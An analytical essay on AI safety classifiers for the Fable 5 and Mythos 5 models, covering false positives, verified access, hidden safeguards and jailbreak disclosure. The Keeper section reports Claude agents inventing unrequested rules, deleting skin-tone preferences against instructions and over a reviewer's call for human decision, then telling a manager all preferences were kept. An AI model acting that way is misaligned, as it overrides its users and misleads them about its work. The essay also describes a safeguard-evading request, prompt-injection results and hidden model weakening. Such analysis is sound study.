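Suppose a service receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The classifier would block about 1,000 harmless requests and at most ten harmful ones. The table shows the case where it blocks all ten.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
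|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

The trade-off is worse when the developer adds a classifier after a fix. If the retrained model already refuses nine of the ten attacks, the classifier can prevent only one more but still blocks 1,000 harmless requests.

Wrong blocks may be acceptable if each one wastes a minute and a successful attack does great damage. But a developer that closed accounts after a single block would mostly close those of innocent people.

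Programmers who use a model as an agent are more likely to be blocked by mistake, because the agent may send hundreds of requests in one session. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a session of 200 requests has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrong block, if the mistakes are independent. In practice the mistakes cluster in certain kinds of work, so a session spent on a login page may trigger the classifier repeatedly and one spent on a spreadsheet may not trigger it at all.

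### Refusals and computing costs

Sharma and colleagues found that the original Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. The classifiers also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. A company that spent $1 million a month on computing would pay another $237,000, and its customers would probably share that cost, including those who never asked about chemistry.

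Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2026 successor refused 0.05 per cent of requests in production traffic. This is a large improvement, although the earlier system's refusal rate comes from a different model and period, so the two are not strictly comparable. The successor also needed about a fortieth of the computing that their exchange classifier required when it checked everything, because the probe passes on only a small part of the traffic.

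Few everyday requests come close to the weapons topics that both systems cover. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing.

### Fable 5 from June to November

Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 affected far more ordinary work. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the rate may differ greatly between users. CSO, a trade publication for security managers, reported on first tests by Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Fable 5 handed his routine incident response, detection and forensic work to Opus 4.8.

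The classifier that Anthropic added on 1 July for the Amazon technique made such interruptions more frequent. Since then, Anthropic has announced three reductions.

The first was in biology. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked, and says the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could now explain lab results, discuss symptoms and give clinicians more help. It still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use it for their research.

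When Anthropic repeated the 85 per cent figure in September, it described the figure as a drop in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That is a narrower claim than a drop in all biology fallbacks, so a specialist such as a toxicologist may have noticed little change.

The second reduction came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that the new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives". It also tells users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session, which is a different measure because it includes correct interventions.

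Part of the gain came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times a week, 35 of them during such searches. Allowing the searches removes those 35 interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the classifier also makes 25 fewer mistakes elsewhere, the total falls by 60 per cent. Anthropic did not publish how much of the actual reduction came from each change. Both changes help users, but the new rule also lets attackers search for vulnerabilities, while better accuracy need not help them.

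The size of the reduction also depends on the starting point. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which had become stricter in July. If the July classifier had doubled interventions from 100 a week to 200, a 60 per cent cut would leave 80, only a fifth below the June level.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including drops of about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. If those were the only two categories, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks would have been in cybersecurity.

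Together, the September and November figures would mean about 84 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than in August. This estimate is rough because the September figure covers Claude Code sessions and the November one covers three products. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. Fable still hands off requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit generation and most biology research.

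### What a fallback costs the user

A benchmark gives some idea of how much a fallback lowers the quality of the work. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that none of the 66 tasks is about cybersecurity. They cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs.

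paddo considers the gap real because the standard error is about two points per model. But if the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is nearly three points, so chance could account for part of a gap of 5.1. Fable would probably lose fewer points with the newer safeguards.

A fallback can also make a harmless user less safe, because the older model may be easier to attack. Anthropic tested how well Fable 5.1 resisted prompt injection with its production safeguards switched on. In one evaluation that paddo describes, every successful attack came from an answer by the fallback model, and none came from Fable 5.1's own 2,826 answers. In another, 21 of the 29 successful attacks ran on a fallback. These tests contained many requests that looked dangerous, so fallbacks were much more common than in ordinary use. Still, someone whose agent trips the classifier while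 reading an untrusted web page may get the model more likely to follow a hidden instruction.

### Who bears the cost

The safeguards mostly interrupt people whose work resembles an attack, such as security analysts who study malware and biologists who study pathogens. Ordinary developers run into the same blocks when they repair their own products.

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account by one such developer. The author asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he works on. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which demonstrated the problem, helped to fix it and confirmed the repair. The post does not say which Claude model was involved, and one case cannot show how often this happens.

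Block counts leave out customers who adopt his solution. Once they switch to an open-weight model, Anthropic no longer monitors them or includes them in its statistics. If the customers whom the safeguards interrupt most often leave, the average number of blocks falls even though the classifier has not improved. There is some evidence that customers were considering switching. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

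### Verified access

A developer can loosen the safeguards for some of these people after checking who they are. Anthropic does this for security work through its Cyber Verification Program, which is open to paying customers. Until October 2026, approval loosened the safeguards only on certain Opus and Sonnet models, so a security team outside Project Glasswing could be approved and still have no access to Mythos. The programme now includes Mythos and has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes as follows.

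| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

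The real wait can be longer. Anthropic warns that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews, and it examines every Specialized application together with the US government. The target for a decision or a request for more information also rose from two business days in an earlier version of the page to seven in the October version. Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service wait about five more business days for Mythos after approval.

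An individual applicant needs a physical passport, driving licence or similar photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an identity-checking company, holds the images. Anthropic says it does not copy them but can look at the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. Organisations must give their registration details and confirm that they meet certain security standards. Even for Defense Access, they must replace the keys their programs use to reach Claude at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived keys.

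Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. This is a problem for companies that have promised their own customers not to share data. An earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with a zero-retention agreement. Organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now keep it, but others have to accept retention. The claim by techtipsy that applicants forfeit any exemption is therefore too broad. Anthropic is also testing a system that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure. Help Net Security reports that it is in private beta with companies including Salesforce and Stripe.

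Anthropic warns that approved participants may still be blocked from doing work their tier allows. A security firm needs separate permission to use the programme for its clients. Small firms may not qualify for Red Team Access, and most people who have just started out alone won't. A testing firm must have an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability, or else have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.

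Anthropic worked with the US government to develop a similar programme for biologists. When Fable 5.1 came out, the programme had only just enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations.

Verified access is most useful to specialists who would otherwise trigger the safeguards every day. It is much less useful to a developer who fixes one security bug a month, because even a two-day review takes longer than the fix. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security without joining the programme. They receive the findings but cannot give the model their own instructions, which makes misuse harder.

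### How targeted safeguards accumulate

From the start, Fable 5 had safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), according to CSO. It also had a set for people developing frontier language models, and Anthropic at first hid its interventions from them. When Anthropic agreed to make these interventions visible, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it adjusted the classifiers to new threats. Three weeks later, it added the classifier for the Amazon technique.

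A developer can easily end up with more safeguards than it would choose if it started again. A reported attack gives it a reason to add one, often with a deadline and people watching how it responds. Nothing similar prompts it to remove one. An employee who removes a safeguard may be blamed if the attack returns, while the users who would benefit are scattered and may not know which safeguard blocked them.

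Each addition can also look harmless by itself. Suppose a developer installs 20 classifiers over two years, and each wrongly blocks 0.02 per cent of harmless requests. The team behind each classifier sees only 200 false positives per million harmless requests, but together the classifiers could block up to 4,000. In an agent session of 200 harmless requests, the chance of at least one wrong block would rise from about 4 per cent with one classifier to about 55 per cent with all 20, if the mistakes are independent. The developer should set a limit on false positives for the whole system. A team that wants to add a classifier would then have to show that the total would stay within the limit, or make an existing classifier more accurate.

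### When to narrow or retire a safeguard

The July classifier for Fable 5 may already be mostly unnecessary, because since September users have been able to ask directly for the vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers got by asking for repairs. Of the behaviour in the Amazon report, only the exploit demonstration still seems to need blocking. Anthropic did not say in its announcement of Fable 5.1 whether it had removed the July classifier, limited it to exploits or merged it into the new safeguards.

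A change in the rules is one good reason to review a safeguard, and another is evidence that it no longer stops anything the other layers would miss. The developer in the invented report could take the roughly 2,000 requests that the thriller classifier blocked in a month and send them to the retrained model in a closed test system. If the model wrote a working password stealer for only two of them, the classifier blocked about 1,000 harmless requests for each attack that only it stopped. The developer would have to keep blocked requests for a while to run this test, which is a legitimate reason to retain data, though some customers dislike the practice.

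A low count alone doesn't justify removing the classifier, because attackers may have given up on the technique while it was being blocked and could return to it once they noticed the change. The developer should also have testers write new variants and try them on the system without the classifier. If the other layers still stop nearly all of them, the case for removal is much stronger.

The developer could also remove a safeguard when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. GLM 5.3 could demonstrate and repair techtipsy's bug, which suggests that blocking Claude from doing so kept little from attackers. As with the Amazon finding, the developer would have to repeat the comparison on harder code before loosening the rule for everyone.

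Narrowing a safeguard is often better than removing it. Anthropic's biology update shows how much a developer can gain by describing permitted uses more carefully. The thriller classifier could ignore hacker scenes and block only answers that contain working malicious code. If a general malware classifier already catches those answers, the developer can add the thriller examples to the general classifier's training data and switch off the separate one. The developer should keep the original prompts as a regression test.

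Evidence of this kind counts for less when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Even if the biology classifier stopped no real attacks for several years, that would be a weak reason to unblock virology, because such attempts are probably very rare. Anthropic would need evidence that the model can't provide dangerous help, or that another safeguard reliably blocks that help.

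A developer that hosts its model can remove a safeguard gradually. It can start by letting a classifier record requests without blocking them for a small share of users, and restore blocking within hours if attacks succeed. It could also give each targeted safeguard an end date at installation, perhaps six months away. The safeguard would then lapse unless someone showed what it still catches and whom it blocks.

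## What added safeguards cost in transparency

When a safeguard wrongly blocks an answer, the user can rephrase the question, complain or try another model, but only if she knows that the safeguard intervened. Developers have a reason not to tell her, because the same notice helps attackers find a way around the safeguard.

A developer can disclose any of four things about a safeguard without disclosing the others. In the invented report, the developer could announce that it has a classifier for malicious code in fiction, tell a novelist that the classifier has just blocked her chapter, publish the rule that stories may not contain working malicious programs, or explain how the classifier recognises such programs.

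| What the developer discloses | Who needs it most | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard exists | Customers choosing a model, and the researchers and officials who assess it | Little, if blocked requests would soon reveal it anyway |
| That it acted on this request | The user who received the answer | Immediate feedback on every attempt |
| What rule it applies | People whose work comes close to the rule, such as security engineers | A list of what to disguise and which similar tasks are allowed |
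| How it detects violations | Independent testers | Help in building a copy to practise on |

The hardest trade-off is whether to tell users about individual interventions. An attacker with 50 wordings of the thriller request can see within seconds which ones trigger a notice. But leaving out the notice would not hinder him much, because he can run the program and see whether it steals passwords. Secrecy works better when a bad answer is hard to recognise. Bad advice on training a large model, for example, may look sound until somebody has spent days of computing on it. Honest users can't recognise the bad advice either, so secrecy also does them the most harm in these cases.

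### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it notified users if the cybersecurity or biology safeguards intervened. It did not do so for requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the system card, the long document of test results that accompanies a new model. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, according to which Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model. Anthropic would instead "limit effectiveness" through methods such as these:

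- **Prompt modification** changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding instructions that the user never sees.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights, which the developer can switch on for some requests and leave off for others.

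The safeguards covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that spread training across many computers. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026).

The words "such as" leave open which methods Fable 5 used. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguards as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", so they weakened the model while it was answering. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and caused what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, but Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the answers became. Its account also doesn't mention any attempt to plant errors on purpose, which some users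 later alleged. Still, a model that reasons less well is likely to make more mistakes, and users would have taken them for Fable 5's normal mistakes.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. It also had a commercial interest, since its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it labelled the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a system card heading. These mixed motives make the secrecy harder to accept, because customers can't check whether the company has kept to the narrow purpose it announced.

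### The reversal in June

The hidden measures drew an immediate, hostile reaction. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics expected them to prevent academics from benchmarking Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Others objected only to the secrecy. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, but calls the original approach a serious mistake.

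Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would replace the hidden measures with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The company told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison, who quoted the statement, would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguards because hidden ones are harder to probe and can therefore be narrower. An attacker who sees every block can work out the boundary between blocked and allowed requests, so the developer has to block a wider range, including more harmless requests. Anthropic therefore expected more false positives from the visible version.

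The argument is sound about the number of interventions, but it leaves out how much each one burdens the user. Suppose the visible safeguard intervenes in 900 requests per million and the hidden one in 300. The hidden safeguard is then the lighter burden only if each of its interventions burdens the user less than three times as much as a visible one. A user might lose ten minutes working with a weaker model after a visible intervention, but a hidden one might leave her searching her own code for a week for a mistake she didn't make. The hidden safeguard can also burden users in the other 999,700 requests, since nobody who gets a disappointing answer can be sure that the safeguard didn't affect it.

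Hiding the safeguard also offered limited protection against well-funded rivals. A competing laboratory could give Fable 5 similar problems, some mentioning frontier models and some not, and compare the success rates. If the mention lowered the rate from 80 to 60 per cent, about 80 problems of each kind would usually be enough to show it. A large company can easily afford this test, unlike a student with one failing training run.

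Visible safeguards also let users find errors. Understanding AI reported that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system switched him to a weaker model. After the example was published, the same question got a normal answer. It isn't clear whether his complaint led to the correction, but he could not have complained if the system hadn't notified him of the switch.

### The complaints of November

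Accusations that Claude was sabotaging people's work spread in late November 2026, more than five months after Anthropic withdrew the hidden measures. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of these accusations.

Astropulse, an artist who makes image-generating models, built one with Claude's help that still drew broken game characters after 24,000 training steps. A model built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon drew clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had also ignored his instructions. One project with each assistant is not enough to show whether Claude interfered deliberately or simply engineered the model badly.

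The other case came with more documentation. Jake Kozloski runs Keeper, a matchmaking company. Its staff had told Claude to test members' stated preferences about looks, including skin tone, and to keep them unless they hurt accuracy. By his account, Claude agreed, but one of its helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and another added skin tone to the rule. An agent later deleted the skin-tone preferences, even though a review agent had said a human should decide. Claude then drafted a message telling a manager that every preference had been included. Keeper says about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

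All of this is Keeper's own account. Neon, a competitor's model, summarised the timeline, and Kozloski had begun with a leading question by asking Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code.

Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and blamed a fault he called excessive caution. According to Infobae's *“Claude no sabotea el trabajo”, asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Claude makes up extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Until Anthropic corrects this in a later model, it advises users to ask Claude to review its own rules and drop those it no longer needs.

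According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, Arbus said that Anthropic does not weaken answers about AI research while a model is running, though it did for the first two days of Fable 5. He said the excessive caution also appeared in Opus 5.5 and in Anthropic's internal work.

His explanation fits the Keeper case better than a hidden safeguard does. The rule was about dating preferences, not frontier models, and the agents wrote it down and passed it on to each other. Keeper's records also list Opus 5.5 as co-author of the code. The working notes of Claude's agents are therefore a much more useful starting point for finding out why it ignored an instruction than asking Claude afterwards. Drew Breunig, a software founder quoted by Soha, points out that chatbots nearly always apologise when accused, even if they made the right choice.

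Breunig also thinks Anthropic has lost the trust of people who work at the forefront of AI. The hidden measures lasted about two days, but they gave customers a reason to suspect the company whenever later work went wrong. Outdated information made this worse. On 27 November, EconoTimes was still reporting the system card's original text as if the measures were in force.

A newer restriction added to the confusion. Help Net Security reports that while training Fable 5.2, Anthropic limited its progress in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. It performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas. Anthropic could not notify users when the limit takes effect, because it is part of the model and affects every relevant answer. But this is much less deceptive than weakening a model for some requests only, because Anthropic disclosed the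 limit and researchers who benchmark Fable 5.2 measure the same model that everyone else uses.

Outsiders still have trouble judging how large the reduction is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that the research organisation METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version is a sensible way to find out how dangerous the model could be, but it doesn't show customers what the released version can do.

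### Debugging code and running a benchmark

A developer that restricts a request can hand it to a weaker model and say so, refuse it and give a reason, or silently substitute a weaker answer. Suppose a programmer asks why her training script fails. If the developer tells her that a weaker model answered, she knows to check the answer more carefully. If the developer refuses, she has no answer but knows to look elsewhere. If the developer silently substitutes a weaker answer, it looks like the best model's work, and she may build on it.

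As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 per cent of Fable 5's ordinary answers contain a faulty repair. A hidden safeguard replaces one in ten of the programmer's answers with a weaker one, and half of those are faulty. In 100 answers, she can expect 4.5 ordinary faults and 5 from the safeguard. Because she doesn't know about the safeguard, she is likely to blame her data or her own understanding for more than half of the faults.

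For researchers, the main problem is that the safeguard distorts measurements. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 equally difficult questions, of which the safeguard flags 200. The main model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and the weaker model answers 60 per cent correctly.

| What the developer does | Score | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Visible fallback | 76%, with the 200 flagged answers marked | How the whole product performs, and how the main model performs on the other 800 |
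| Refusal with a reason | 64% if refusals count as wrong, or 80% of the 800 answered | How the main model performs on the questions it answered, but nothing about the rest |
| Silent substitution | 76% | Nothing reliable about either model, because she credits every answer to the main one |

Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5 show why marking fallbacks is useful. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent and Fable 5 scored 84.3. Anthropic disclosed that 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's trials had fallen back to Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7 per cent alone. If the flagged tasks had been typical, the fallbacks should have lowered Fable 5's score by only about one point, not 3.7. Perhaps Opus 4.8 is unusually weak on those tasks, or changing models partway through hurts performance, or the difference is partly chance. Without the fallback figure, nobody outside the company would have known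 that the gap was larger than expected.

How users are notified depends on the product they use. In Anthropic's own apps, the system falls back to Opus automatically and tells the user which model answered. A company that builds its own product on Fable 5 gets a refusal by default, with a category that gives the reason. It can choose automatic fallback instead, and the response will record the change of model. But if the company's product doesn't display that record, its customers won't be told that the model changed, even though Anthropic disclosed it to the company. Researchers who use such a product should ask for the records before they trust a score.

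### Can a safeguard stay secure when its design is known?

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, should need to stay hidden. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to security systems generally. They assume that attackers will eventually learn the design, and that outside experts can find mistakes in it only if they are allowed to see it.

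Restrictions written as ordinary code fit the principle well. OpenAI can explain exactly what Lockdown Mode blocks, because an attacker who knows that ChatGPT can't reach the live web still can't make it do so. The same goes for CaMeL's security rules, as long as they are well written.

A learned classifier fits much less well. The developer can publish how it built the classifier and keep the weights secret, so the weights look like a key. Anthropic has done this with its Constitutional Classifiers, down to the formula that combines the scores. But weights make a poor key for several reasons:

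- **They leak.** A wrong guess at a good cipher's key tells an attacker nothing about how close he was. A classifier tends to give similar scores to similar requests, so each blocked or accepted prompt is a clue to what will get through.
- **Attackers can approximate them.** Someone who knows the rules and the training method can build a rough copy with many of the same blind spots and practise on it without the developer noticing.
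- **They are slow to replace.** A new cipher key takes moments to make and has nothing to do with the old one. A retrained classifier takes far longer, and it may still miss many of the same attacks.

Developers also cannot define a harmful request as exactly as a cipher's designer can define the cipher's task, which is to hide every message from anyone without the key. Some attacks will get past any classifier, and a complete description of the classifier would help people find those attacks.

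This is a fair argument for keeping the weights, the thresholds and the scores of individual requests secret, but not for relying on that secrecy. A developer can let its testers see everything, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-5.6, and judge the safeguard by how well it holds up, without counting on any protection that secrecy adds after release.

The argument also doesn't justify hiding the safeguard's existence or its rules. Anthropic published lists of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block and allow, along with related activities the classifiers ignore, such as cheating in games and solving CAPTCHAs. Attackers can use the lists to see which requests to disguise, but most could have guessed that ransomware was forbidden. Defenders can also learn things they had no way to guess, such as whether a block on their log analysis is intended or a mistake they can report.

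A developer could safely publish more than this, including the false positive rate for each kind of work, the types of attack it tested and the date it last changed the rules. The date is especially useful to researchers, who need to know whether two benchmark runs used the same safeguards. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change over time, so a score from June may not be repeatable in September even if the model's name hasn't changed.

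### Who gets to see the attack

In June, secrecy about the attack was a bigger problem than secrecy about the classifier. The US government ordered restrictions on two models after a report from Amazon that almost nobody outside the companies and the government could read. According to Moussouris, the signatories of the open letter were staking their reputations on the belief that nothing in the report could justify the order. They may have been right, but both they and the government were asking the public to trust their judgement of evidence it could not see.

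Software companies handle such reports through a process called coordinated disclosure. Moussouris helped write the international standards for it. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company and gives it time to prepare a fix. That person publishes the details once the fix is out, often by an agreed deadline so that the company can't delay indefinitely. Users get time to install the patch, and outside experts can then check whether it is complete. Having the technical details allowed researchers to show that the first patches for several zero-days had failed.

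Jailbreaks don't fit this routine neatly. Retraining rarely removes a jailbreak completely, so it may never be clear when publishing it is safe. A working prompt is also easier to use than most software flaws, because anyone can paste it into a chat window. The same prompt may work on models from other companies, so the finder may have to warn several of them and wait for the slowest. Software has this problem too when many products share the same faulty code, and Moussouris set up Microsoft's first programme for coordinating fixes across several companies.

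In one respect publication should be easier, at least for hosted models, because nobody has to wait months for users to update.

Anthropic endorses disclosure for software, but its draft severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower discoverability score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger. But because publishing the jailbreak would raise its score, the developer has an argument for asking the researcher to stay silent. An agreed publication date would limit how long that argument applies.

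The Amazon report could have been handled much as software flaws are. Before acting, the government could have shown it to several independent experts in confidence. Amazon or Anthropic could then have published a summary with the number of attempts, the kinds of vulnerability and the results for weaker models, leaving out the exploit code. This might have taken a few days, which would have been too slow if officials believed an attack was imminent. But Anthropic's models were offline for more than two weeks, so outsiders would have had time to examine the evidence while the order was in force.

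By the time Fable 5 returned, news reports had printed the request that got past its safeguards, and Anthropic said it could block that technique. Withholding the rest of the report could then protect little except any working exploit code and details of bugs that maintainers had not yet patched.
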